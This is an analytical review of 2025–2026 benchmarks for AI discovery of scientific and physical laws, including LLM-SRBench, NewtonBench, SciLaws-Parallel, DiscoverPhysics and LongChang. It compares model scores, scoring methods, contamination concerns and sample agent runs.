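The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but that figure covers only materials science. The best combination of method and model, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, averages about 13.5% across all fields, weighted by number of tasks.

Most of the systems found formulas that predicted well more often than they found the right formula. In one chemistry example, the hidden law added a multiple of A to a multiple of cos(log(A + 1)). LLM-SR, running on Llama-3.1-8B, submitted a cubic polynomial in A with an extra term for time. A wrong formula of this kind can still predict well because a polynomial can closely approximate the cosine. For every A between 0 and 1, 1 − 0.094A − 0.137A² is within 1% of cos(log(A + 1)), so it would be hard to distinguish the two at this tolerance using data from that range.

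### The 2026 results

Several papers from 2026 use a tolerance of 1% instead of 10%. Most also discard the worst 5% of test points for each task, so that one extreme error doesn't decide the result.

Pang and colleagues reduced the budget from 1,000 to 400 candidate formulas per task. With Qwen3-4B, which is even smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, their method solved 50.5% of LSR-Transform at the 1% tolerance, compared with 30.9% for the best earlier method they tested.

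*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one model four roles (proposing formulas, analysing errors, simplifying and reviewing), each of which sees different parts of the search history. With Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models from the 2025 tests, the system averaged 48.3% over the four fields of LSR-Synth. LLM-SR averaged 24.0% with the same model in the paper's comparison, so a large part of the improvement since 2025 doesn't depend on newer models. The 48.3% average counts each field equally, although there are nearly twice as many physics tasks as the 24 biology tasks. Weighted by task, the average is about 44%. The 48.3% figure also combines results on training and validation data, which makes it less strict than a score on unseen test points.

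*Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes HarnessSR, which automatically improves the instructions and workflow of an agent that directs a search program such as PySR. The researchers improved the agent on a separate set of synthetic tasks, then froze it. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the agent solved 65.4% of LSR-Synth using an average of 23 model calls per task, compared with 5.4% for the same model with the initial instructions and workflow. SR-Scientist, an agent that writes its own analysis code, solved 46.5% with the same model and roughly sixteen times as many calls.

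*Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest numerical scores. Its system gives a language model a library of 33 tools that look for patterns, fit families of equations and check the results. The table compares these systems at the 1% tolerance, after discarding the worst 5% of points.

| System | Base model | LSR-Synth | LSR-Transform |
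|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 24.6% (average of four fields) | 50.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% (average of four fields) | 40.5% |
| SR-Scientist | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.5% | – |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.4% | – |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96.1% | 83.8% |
| Their tools, without a model | None | 95.4% | – |

Li, Zhang and colleagues' system scores 79.1% on LSR-Synth and 75.7% on LSR-Transform when they count every test point. A simple program that runs each tool once, in a fixed order, scores 77.5% and 75.7%. The language model therefore adds 1.6 percentage points on LSR-Synth and nothing on LSR-Transform.

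The tools also had an advantage over the other systems because GPT-5.5 built the library by working through LSR-Synth and LSR-Transform, diagnosing its failures and adding tools for the kinds of equation it had missed. Before this process, the tools solved 3.6% of LSR-Transform without a model. Some of the finished tools fit the same families of equation as the benchmark, such as saturating or oscillating reaction rates. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked the tools for the benchmark's specific formulas and tested them on other collections. On an extended set of 240 Feynman problems not used to build them, the tools alone solved 62.1%, compared with 44.6% for the best published method. The library is clearly useful beyond LLM-SRBench, but its LLM-SRBench score does not fairly measure how it would do on unfamiliar laws. HarnessSR's score of 65.4% is lower but comes from tasks it had not trained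 on.

The other differences between the papers are smaller or harder to correct for. Shojaee and colleagues report 43 physics tasks in LSR-Synth but list 44 physics equations. Some later papers, including *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026), therefore count 129 tasks, while others, such as *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (2026), count 128. One task changes a score by less than a percentage point. The choice of model matters more. SR-Scientist reached 63.6% with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, in the results that Li, Zhang and colleagues quote. None of the systems in the table ran on a frontier model, so these scores may understate what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

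It is much less clear whether symbolic accuracy has improved. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) argues that it should be the most important measure, because the aim is to find a precise, interpretable equation rather than a complicated one that roughly fits. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 as its LLM judge, found symbolic accuracy in single digits across the methods it compared. However, *AutoSR* (2026) reports a system that found an exactly equivalent formula for all six LSR-Transform laws in a selected group, in 6 to 17 minutes each. Six selected tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that current systems can get the form exactly right.

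### One algebraic step from memory

Critics of LSR-Transform point out that a rearranged law is still a known law. In the oscillator task, the description and variable names suggest an oscillator's energy. A model that remembers the energy equation can check it against a row of the table, where ¼ × 2 × 10 × 4 equals 20, and then solve it for ω, using the data only to confirm what it already knew. The designers made this easier by keeping only laws that SymPy could solve and by removing the longest formulas, which probably left many of the rearrangements closest to the originals. The filter against recall relied on Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger model might recognise some of the laws that remain.

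A baseline in Pang and colleagues' experiments supports the objection. In this baseline, the model proposes many formulas and the program keeps the best, without LLM-SR's step-by-step refinement. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline solved 34.2% of LSR-Transform at the 1% tolerance, the same as LLM-SR. On LSR-Synth, LLM-SR did better in all four fields, for example by 16.7% to 2.8% in chemistry. Refinement seems to have been useful only when the model couldn't guess the law. With Qwen3-4B the pattern was weaker, and the baseline beat LLM-SR in materials science.

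Shojaee and colleagues designed LSR-Transform to test whether a system can work with a known law in an unfamiliar form, and combining a remembered equation with algebra and a check against data is arguably a reasonable way to do that. They don't claim that it tests the discovery of new laws, and *From Score to Diagnosis* argues that LSR-Synth is the better test of discovery from data because LSR-Transform may be more open to memorization.

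LSR-Synth partly meets the objection. Rearranging −kA cannot produce the added term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), so the system has to find that term another way. It can still recall the familiar terms, as the designers intended. It may also be able to guess some of the new terms, because a language model invented them and another language model may produce similar ones. Without data, GPT-4o-mini identified two of the 44 physics laws (4.5%).

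The protection may also weaken with time. Shojaee and colleagues published all the LSR-Synth equations with their paper in 2025, so the training data of any later model could include them. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved none of the LSR-Synth tasks without its tools, but this does not rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized the form of a law would still have struggled to fit the constants to within 1% without tools.

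## Altered physical laws behind an experimental interface

An agent in NewtonBench or SciLaws-Parallel starts without data, unlike the systems tested on LLM-SRBench. It chooses values for the input variables, a simulator returns the result, and the agent has to identify the law within a limited number of experiments. NewtonBench alters textbook laws, while SciLaws-Parallel adds new structure to formulas from current research.

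### How NewtonBench alters a law

NewtonBench covers 12 areas of physics, such as gravitation, heat conduction, refraction and radioactive decay. Zheng and colleagues took one textbook law from each area and altered it in three ways to make three easy laws. They changed each easy law further to make a medium one, then changed the medium law to make a hard one. This gives nine laws per area and 108 in total. Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. The table shows the nine laws for the gravitational force, where G′ is a constant.

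| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G′m₁m₂/r^1.5 | G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |
| 2 | G′m₁/r² | G′m₁/r^2.6 | G′m₁^1.3/r^2.6 |
| 3 | G′m₁²m₂²/r² | G′m₁²m₂²r² | G′(m₁² + m₂²)r² |

A change can't introduce a new variable or simply undo an earlier change, and two changes in a row can't produce a result that a single change could have. Each change is also supposed to make the law more complex, though a few of the easy laws, such as G′m₁/r², leave out a variable instead. An agent that assumes both masses matter will get G′m₁/r² wrong.

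Adjusting the constant keeps the units consistent for any exponent, so consistent units don't make a law plausible. Zheng and colleagues also sorted the laws by plausibility. By a count of their list, 70 of the 108 laws respect the usual structure of physical laws, 14 break it in a minor way and 24 in a major way. In the law G′m₁/r², for example, the force depends on only one of the two bodies, so they don't pull on each other equally. In one of the altered heat laws, the heat needed to warm an object grows without limit as the temperature change shrinks to zero.

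### Bare equations and larger systems

In the simplest setting, the agent measures the target quantity directly. For gravitation, it sets the two masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force. By one count, 47 of the 108 laws are plain products of powers, such as G′m₁^1.3/r^2.6. An agent can solve these by doubling one variable at a time. If doubling m₁ multiplies the force by 2.46, the exponent is log₂ 2.46, or about 1.3.

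This doesn't work for the hard law G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5, because m₁ has no fixed exponent. With m₂ = 1, doubling m₁ from 1 to 2 multiplies the force by 9/4 = 2.25, but doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies the force by 25/9, or about 2.78. The agent has to realise that the masses act through their sum. It could check this by comparing masses of 1 and 3 with masses of 2 and 2, which should give the same force.

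The other two settings place the law inside a larger system. In the simple system for the speed of sound, the agent sets the temperature T of a gas, its molar mass M, its adiabatic index γ (which affects how the gas responds to compression) and the distance d to a wall. The simulator uses the hidden law to calculate the speed of sound v, but returns only the time an echo takes to come back, t = 2d/v. The agent receives an explanation of how the echo works, but has to find the law for v.

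In the real law, v = √(γRT/M), where R is a constant. Doubling the temperature therefore shortens the echo time to about 71% of its original value. One of the altered laws has T² in place of T, so doubling the temperature halves the time.

On average, a simple system adds 1.75 equations with about five mathematical operations, and a complex system adds 2.42 equations with about eight. The agent has to work back through these equations before it can determine how the target quantity behaves.

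Agents can run up to 200 experiments, in ten rounds of up to 20. The measurements are exact unless the researchers add noise. In the instructions, the researchers warn agents that the laws of physics may differ from those of our universe. At the end, the agent submits its law as a short Python function, and an LLM judge compares its form with that of the hidden law. The constants can have different values, but the exponents must match exactly, so 4.03 doesn't count as 4.

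### GPT-4.1 on an easy gravity law

One published transcript shows GPT-4.1 working without a code interpreter on the easy law G′m₁m₂/r^1.5, where G′ is 6.674 × 10⁻⁵. In the first round, the model ran 20 experiments with values spanning many orders of magnitude. Two masses of 10⁻¹⁵ at a distance of 10⁻⁸ gave a force of 6.674 × 10⁻²³, and two masses of 10¹⁵ at a distance of 10⁸ gave 6.674 × 10¹³.

GPT-4.1 then kept both masses at 2 and repeatedly doubled the distance, starting from 4. The force was 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 8. The first is 2.83 times the second, and log₂ 2.83 is 1.5, so these two measurements were enough to find the exponent of 1.5. GPT-4.1 collected more data but never made this calculation. It submitted 6.674 × 10⁻⁵ × m₁m₂/r², which uses the exponent of 2 from the real law.

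This formula did not fit the model's own data. At a distance of 4, it gives half the measured force, and for the two measurements from the first round it is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's inability to compute precisely. In a second transcript, GPT-4.1 used a Python interpreter to test the inverse-square law against its measurements, and this time it found the correct law.

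### Results by difficulty and setting

Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models. Without a code interpreter, GPT-5 identified 75.9% of the laws overall and 40.3% in the hardest combination, which pairs hard laws with complex systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 65.4% overall and 16.7% in the hardest combination. None of the other nine models reached 6% there. GPT-4.1 and the two other models that don't reason at length before answering scored below 10% overall.

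The next table shows how four of the models did with a Python interpreter. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers on 36 tasks, averaged over four attempts.

| Setting | Law | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare equation | Easy | 90.3 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 52.1 |
| Bare equation | Medium | 89.6 | 85.4 | 73.6 | 31.9 |
| Bare equation | Hard | 82.6 | 66.7 | 52.1 | 20.1 |
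| Simple system | Easy | 88.2 | 86.1 | 75.0 | 29.2 |
| Simple system | Medium | 78.5 | 72.9 | 51.4 | 10.4 |
| Simple system | Hard | 59.0 | 43.1 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Complex system | Easy | 74.3 | 60.4 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| Complex system | Medium | 59.0 | 45.8 | 20.1 | 2.1 |
| Complex system | Hard | 38.2 | 22.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Moving from an easy law to a hard one lowers GPT-5's score by about 8 points in the bare setting, and putting an easy law in a complex system lowers it by 16. Making both changes lowers it by 52, far more than the sum. One possible reason is that when a prediction fails, an agent in a complex system can't easily tell whether it has the wrong law or has made a mistake in working back to it.

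Accuracy also varied widely by area of physics. Averaged across models, it was lowest for the Bose–Einstein distribution, an advanced topic in statistical mechanics, at 18.1%. For the law of heat transfer, accuracy fell from 68% in the simple setting to 3.3% in the complex one, while for the speed of sound it fell only from 60% to 45%. The complex heat system adds ten operations and the complex sound system adds seven, so the number of operations probably does not fully explain the difference.

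Few agents came close to using all the experiments they were allowed. Without the interpreter, GPT-5 ran an average of 29 out of 200, and 41 in the hardest combination. GPT-4.1 ran 81 and did much worse. Some researchers now aim to find laws from fewer measurements, as in *Explore, Then Commit* (2026), but NewtonBench agents may sometimes have stopped too early. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) points out that the argument that NewtonBench is solvable assumes a rich enough sample.

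### The effect of noise

Zheng and colleagues added random errors to GPT-5-mini's measurements at four levels, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Even the smallest errors reduced symbolic accuracy by 12% to 16%, and larger ones reduced it further. The formulas' numerical accuracy changed much less. As in LLM-SRBench, the model could find a formula that predicted well but had the wrong form.

Errors of 0.0001 shouldn't hide most exponents. If each measured force is off by about 0.01%, an exponent calculated from one doubling of the distance will typically be off by about 0.0002, so 1.5 would still be easy to recognise. GPT-5-mini may have been relying on its formula to match the data exactly, which no formula does once the measurements contain errors.

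Larger measurement errors can make the task harder for any investigator. In one of the hard laws for the electric force, the distance is raised to the power e (about 2.718). If the agent guesses 2.7 instead, its prediction of how much the force changes when the distance doubles is off by only 1.3%. Errors of 10% in each measurement would hide this difference unless the agent averaged many measurements or compared very different distances.

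### When a code interpreter hurts

The interpreter helped the weaker models and slightly hurt the stronger ones. GPT-4.1 rose from below 10% to 18.9% overall, while GPT-5 fell from 75.9% to 73.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65.4% to 63.7%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a shift from exploration to exploitation, in which the model starts refining its current best idea too early and stops looking for others. Weaker models struggle with arithmetic and mostly use the interpreter as a calculator. Stronger models can already do the arithmetic, so they use the interpreter to fit functions to the data. A fitted function can look good enough to submit even when its form is wrong.

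They looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning by counting phrases associated with exploration, such as "What if" and "Alternatively", and with exploitation, such as "Confirm" and "Verify". When Gemini 2.5 Flash could use the interpreter once instead of never, its share of exploration phrases fell sharply and its accuracy also fell. For Qwen3-235B, a weaker model, the share stayed about the same. They describe this evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

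Their other figures only partly support it. With the interpreter, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran 14 experiments per task instead of 23 and produced a little over half as much text, so it did explore less. But GPT-5-mini, which also lost accuracy at first, ran almost as many experiments as before and wrote about the same amount. GPT-4.1 became more accurate even though it cut its experiments from 81 to 31.

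The overall losses are also small. Repeated runs of the two strongest models with the interpreter varied by about one to two and a half points, close to the size of the drop. In the hardest combination, the interpreter raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 16.7% to 22.2%. HarnessSR's results on LLM-SRBench suggest that the effect may also depend on the instructions for using the tool.

All eleven models tested on NewtonBench date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest was GPT-5. The leading models of 2026 may well score much higher.

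### How SciLaws-Parallel extends a published law

SciLaws-Parallel includes more recent models. Huang and colleagues built it from 118 research problems in six disciplines, using published formulas and the data behind them. In its companion, SciLaws-Real, models look for better formulas for the original data.

For each problem, the researchers start with a published formula whose errors show little pattern. Several language-model agents propose ways to extend or modify it. The researchers discard proposals that don't run, fit the data poorly or break scientific constraints, and a final judge chooses one for its simplicity, plausibility and consistency with the source. In one case, the hidden law is a formula for the strength of ground shaking in an earthquake, with an added term for the energy seismic waves lose as they travel through rock.

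The researchers then fit the coefficients of the new law to the real data. The law won't match the data perfectly, and the differences, called residuals, supply the simulator's noise. The researchers first subtract the average residual among similar inputs. Otherwise the residuals might follow a trend, which would in effect add an unknown term to the hidden law. When an agent makes a measurement, the simulator calculates the law's output and adds a residual picked at random from nearby data points.

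Some real datasets are so noisy that an agent couldn't find the law within its budget. The simulator therefore multiplies the residuals by a factor

α = min(1, √(v_law/(9·v_res))),

where v_law is the variance in the law's output across the inputs and v_res is the variance of the residuals. If v_law is 9 and v_res is 4, α is 0.5. Halving the residuals reduces their variance from 4 to 1, so the law accounts for 9 of the 10 units of total variance. The factor is never above 1, so the simulator can reduce the real noise but can't increase it.

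The agent has 30 turns, in which it can use Python and run up to ten batches of experiments. The size of a batch depends on the original dataset. If the published problem came with 500 rows of training data, the agent can measure 50 points per batch, or 500 in total. It can repeat each measurement up to three times to average out the noise.

In 52 of the problems, the same law applies to several groups, but each group has its own coefficients. One such problem concerns how 14 crystals bend light of different wavelengths. The agent has to find one formula that fits all 14 crystals, adjusting the coefficients for each.

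### The five-level score

An LLM judge compares the submission with the hidden law and gives it one of five scores. The judge's grades agree with those of human experts about as well as the experts' grades agree with each other.

| Score | What the agent recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or an invalid submission |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published base form |
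| 0.75 | The base form and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The complete hidden law |

The table below gives average scores out of 100 for ten of the fourteen models. Every model with a reasoning effort setting ran at medium.

| Model | One group | Several groups | All 118 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.2 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
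| GLM-5.2 | 56.4 | 46.6 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54.2 | 45.7 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5 | 32.2 | 33.5 |

A model that submitted the published formula every time would score 50. Most of these averages are close to 50 or below it, so they may reflect very little discovery. An average of 50 can also come from a mix of complete successes and failures, so the share of tasks in which a model recovered the complete law is more informative. GPT-6 recovered it in 42% of tasks and GPT-4o-mini in none. On the other 58% of tasks, GPT-6 averaged about 53, close to the score for the published formula.

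Still, a model usually has to do some work with the data to score 50. Claude Opus 5.5 could write only 44% of the published formulas without seeing data, and the other models could write fewer. A model that finds a published formula it couldn't have written from memory has inferred something, even if the result isn't new to science.

GPT-6's lead over GPT-5.5 is probably real. The difference is 14.2 points, and when Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, 95% of the estimates fell between 8.9 and 19.7. But they ran each model only once per task, so the range doesn't include variation between runs.

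### Two runs by GPT-5.5

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find how the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air changes over time. It first took three measurements at each of 20 dates. Twelve of the dates were about a month apart, close enough to reveal the seasonal cycle in the real record, and the other eight spanned 1960 to 2025. After seven batches of measurements, it fitted several formulas, including one of the form a + b·e^(ct), which was the form of the hidden law. It submitted a quadratic instead, which followed the data well and scored 0.25.

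GPT-5.5 did better on the 14 crystals. It collected 158 measurements of the refractive index n at different wavelengths λ and compared several standard formulas. It then added a term in λ² to the best of these, which cut the largest error to about 0.0001. The resulting formula,

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²,

matched the hidden law exactly and scored 1. But a comment in its code describes the formula as a known equation "plus IR term", a correction for infrared light. GPT-5.5 may have recognised a familiar kind of correction and used the data to confirm it.

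### A clean change or a plausible addition

The crystal task points to a weakness in the SciLaws-Parallel method. The designers choose additions that make scientific sense, so a model that knows the field can guess which corrections are plausible. The changes in NewtonBench are more arbitrary. An agent that knows physics has no reason to expect that the electric force falls with distance to the power e, so it has to get the exponent from the measurements.

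The two benchmarks also score recall differently. An agent that submits the textbook law in NewtonBench gets no credit, while one that submits the published formula in SciLaws-Parallel gets half credit. Giving half credit is arguably closer to research, where scientists usually start from an existing formula and look for what it misses. SciLaws-Parallel also has noise modelled on real data, whereas the main NewtonBench results come from exact measurements.

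But a missed law is harder to interpret in SciLaws-Parallel. If an added term has only a small effect, the noise may hide it from even a careful agent. All fourteen models failed on the Beer–Lambert law, for instance, but that alone doesn't show whether the models or the permitted measurements were at fault. Both benchmarks also give the agent a list of the relevant variables, the practice that *DiscoverPhysics* criticises.

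Scores on NewtonBench and SciLaws-Parallel aren't interchangeable. GPT-5-mini, the only model in both sets of results, scored 48.1% on NewtonBench with the interpreter, which means it found the correct form of nearly half the laws. It scored 44.7 on SciLaws-Parallel, which is lower than it would have scored by submitting the published formula every time.

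## Simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces and motion

In the simplest NewtonBench tasks, an agent asks for a force and gets a number. In DiscoverPhysics and LongChang, the agent instead sees objects move and has to work out the forces from their motion. It also has to work out whether a force depends on time, direction or something it can't see, and in LongChang it isn't told that there is a law to find.

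### Experiments with particles

A team from Princeton, New York University and other institutions released *DiscoverPhysics* in May 2026. The benchmark has 22 worlds, and the team keeps 11 of them private to protect the test.

The simplest worlds contain two particles, a source fixed at the origin and a probe that can move. The agent sets one property of each particle, p₁ for the source and p₂ for the probe, without knowing what these properties do. It also chooses the probe's starting position and velocity and when to measure it. The simulator moves the probe under the hidden law and returns its positions and velocities, with random errors of about 5% in the positions. The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments and a tool that fits the constants of a proposed law to the data. At the end, it submits a short written explanation and a Python function that predicts the motion.

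Motion is less direct evidence than a force reading. A probe that starts at rest with an acceleration of 0.1 moves only ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125 units in half a second, which noise can easily hide. Over a longer time the probe moves farther, but the force on it changes as its distance from the source changes. The agent therefore usually has to calculate a whole path from its proposed law and compare it with the measured one.

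The table describes eight of the public worlds.

| World | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Gravity | An attraction that falls as 1/r |
| Yukawa | An attraction that almost vanishes beyond a short range |
| Oscillator | A force that alternates between attraction and repulsion |
| Extra dimensions | An attraction that falls as 1/r² at short range and as 1/r further out |
| Ether | A central attraction plus a steady push northward |
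| Hubble | A central attraction plus an outward push that grows with distance |
| Three species | 30 fixed particles in three unlabelled classes, one of which repels |
| Dark matter | 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones that also act on the probes |

The gravity world differs from ours because it is two-dimensional. A force that spreads around a circle weakens as 1/r because the circumference is proportional to r, while a force that spreads over a sphere weakens as 1/r² because the area is proportional to r².

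In the Hubble world, Claude Opus 4.7 earned full marks for an outward acceleration of 0.05r − 8/r, where r is the distance from the centre. The first term is an outward push and the second is an attraction. At r = 2, the push cancels only 2.5% of the attraction, so an agent that kept its probes near the centre could easily miss it. Beyond about r = 12.6, the push is stronger and particles drift away.

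### Two attempts at the oscillator

In the oscillator world, the acceleration towards the source is about

0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2)/r.

The force attracts at time 0, disappears at time 1 and repels at full strength at time 2. But for the first 0.2 time units it stays above 95% of its starting strength, so it looks like a constant attraction.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in four rounds. It noticed that the probes' velocities oscillated, took measurements over a much longer period and fitted a force that varied with time. In another run, it guessed from the early motion that the force was 1/r and constant over time. It then chose even shorter measurement times, too short for the change in the force to be detectable, and submitted its guess after five rounds.

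### Scores for prediction and explanation

The prediction error is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions of new particles, divided by the variance of the true paths. Always predicting the average position would give an error of about 1. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a rubric that a person wrote for each world. In the Yukawa world, an explanation gets full marks if it identifies that the force fades at long range, the approximate scale of the fading, and the correct roles of p₁ and p₂. An explanation that proposes an ordinary power law gets 4 to 6 out of 10.

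A run passes if its error is below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 9 out of 10. The table shows six of the eleven models the team tested.

| Model | Explanation (out of 1) | Prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
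| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Opus 4.7 passed about a quarter of the worlds in a single attempt and half when the best of five attempts was counted. The team's headline result, that the strongest agents pass half the worlds, uses the best-of-five figure.

GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. The team concludes that accurate prediction and understanding don't always go together. The average explanation scores are weak evidence for this, since the gap between the two models is within the margin of error, but some individual runs show it clearly. In the world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of five GPT-5.5 runs found the right force but failed on prediction. One of the test particles passed straight through the source, where the formula divides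 by zero, and the submitted code handled this badly, in one case sending the particle 252 units away.

The opposite happened in a world whose force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the operator behind ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5-397B described an inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave the description 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional operator. That score may be too low, because in two dimensions a fractional Laplacian with an exponent of ½ produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. If this world uses that exponent, the model found the right force and lost marks for not naming the operator that produces it.

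Both leading models failed whenever the law depended on hidden structure. In the three-species world, they gave every particle the same strength in all ten of their runs. In the dark-matter world, neither model proposed invisible particles in any run.

### Chosen and random experiments

The team also ran a version in which the simulator chose the probes' starting points at random and the agent only interpreted the results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both did better when they chose their own experiments. Opus 4.7 kept improving as its limit rose from 2 to 16 rounds. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after 4 rounds, but its predictions kept getting more accurate, which suggests that it settled on a law early and then refined the constants. The open models did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

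Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, found a much larger effect. Their system keeps several rival sets of equations and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. With GPT-5.5, replacing these experiments with random ones lowered the explanation score from 0.75 to 0.47. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested EpiCompass, which records the evidence for and against each hypothesis and makes the agent review the record before submitting. The table compares both systems with simpler agents on the same models.

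| Model | Agent | Explanation (out of 1) | Prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 0.52 | 0.028 | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | EvoSCM | 0.75 | 0.0003 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | ReAct | 0.54 | 0.121 | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | EpiCompass | 0.51 | 0.012 | 15.2% |

EpiCompass cut the prediction error to a tenth without improving the average explanation. EvoSCM improved both, so a better harness can also improve explanations.

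Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Yu and colleagues tested only the public worlds and used a different judge. Zhao and colleagues report 22 worlds, but all their five-attempt pass rates are multiples of one eleventh, so they probably used only the public worlds too. Their GPT-5.5 baseline also passed far fewer worlds than GPT-5.5 did in the original tests.

Experience of a world also helps a model explain it. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 5 write reusable lessons from earlier experiments. Its explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in a world with a ring of particles. The lessons appear to come from other runs in the same world, so they may have included parts of the law.

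### A room with nothing to look for

At the start of a DiscoverPhysics session, the agent learns that it must discover a law and that physics may differ from ours. In LongChang, which *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* introduced in October 2026, the agent starts with only the instruction to explore freely and report what it learns. It has up to 100 turns in a virtual glass room, where it can push, throw, hold, move and release coloured balls and boxes, or wait.

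One room is a control with ordinary physics, three balls and a decorative grey tile. Each of the other 14 rooms has one altered law.

| Room | Altered law |
|---|---|
| 2 | Red balls attract each other |
| 3 | Heavier objects fall more slowly |
| 4 | Gravity rises and falls by 30% every six seconds |
| 5 | Some objects brake when they move fast |
| 6 | Red and blue balls curve to the right as they move |
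| 7 | Objects bounce well on a red tile and badly on a blue one |
| 8 | Objects can't exceed a maximum speed |
| 9 | Red and blue balls slow down over a grey tile and speed up on leaving it |
| 10 | Red and blue balls speed up over a yellow tile |
| 11 | Balls leave a collision 1.8 times as fast as they normally would |
| 12 | Balls swap colours when they touch |
| 13 | Every third contact between red and blue makes both jump |
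| 14 | The green ball copies the red ball's launch velocity 12 seconds later |
| 15 | A force drives the red ball north, but any push or throw pauses it for 10 seconds |

Some of these laws have obvious effects but are hard to identify exactly. In room 12, a red ball and a blue ball change colour when they collide and change back when they collide again. They could be swapping colours, or each could be flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra distinguished between the two explanations by colliding two red balls. Both would have turned blue if each were flipping, but they stayed red.

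Agents can also build tools by describing the parts, joints and springs of a device. Another model reviews the design, and the simulator installs the device if the design passes. One agent built a pendulum to check whether gravity was tilted. In room 15, GPT-6 Astra built a weighing platform, found that the red ball drifted off it, and added walls. When the researchers disabled construction, GPT-6 Astra's discoveries fell from 7 to 2 in 42 runs. But Claude Opus 5 built a working device in 44 of its 45 runs, including control runs, and was credited with no discoveries.

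### The LongChang results

A discovery must pass the judge's checks for both correctness and evidence. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, accepts a law as correct only if the report also identifies the objects the law applies to and the conditions that trigger it. The percentages below cover only the altered rooms, while the number of turns also includes the control.

| Model | Correct law | Supported by evidence | Discovery | Average turns |
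|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 92 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 88 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 9.5% | 0% | 27 |
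| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 85 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46 |

The control shows that models also report laws that don't exist. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 control reports for false anomalies or unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, attributed a ball's longer travel on the grey tile to low friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

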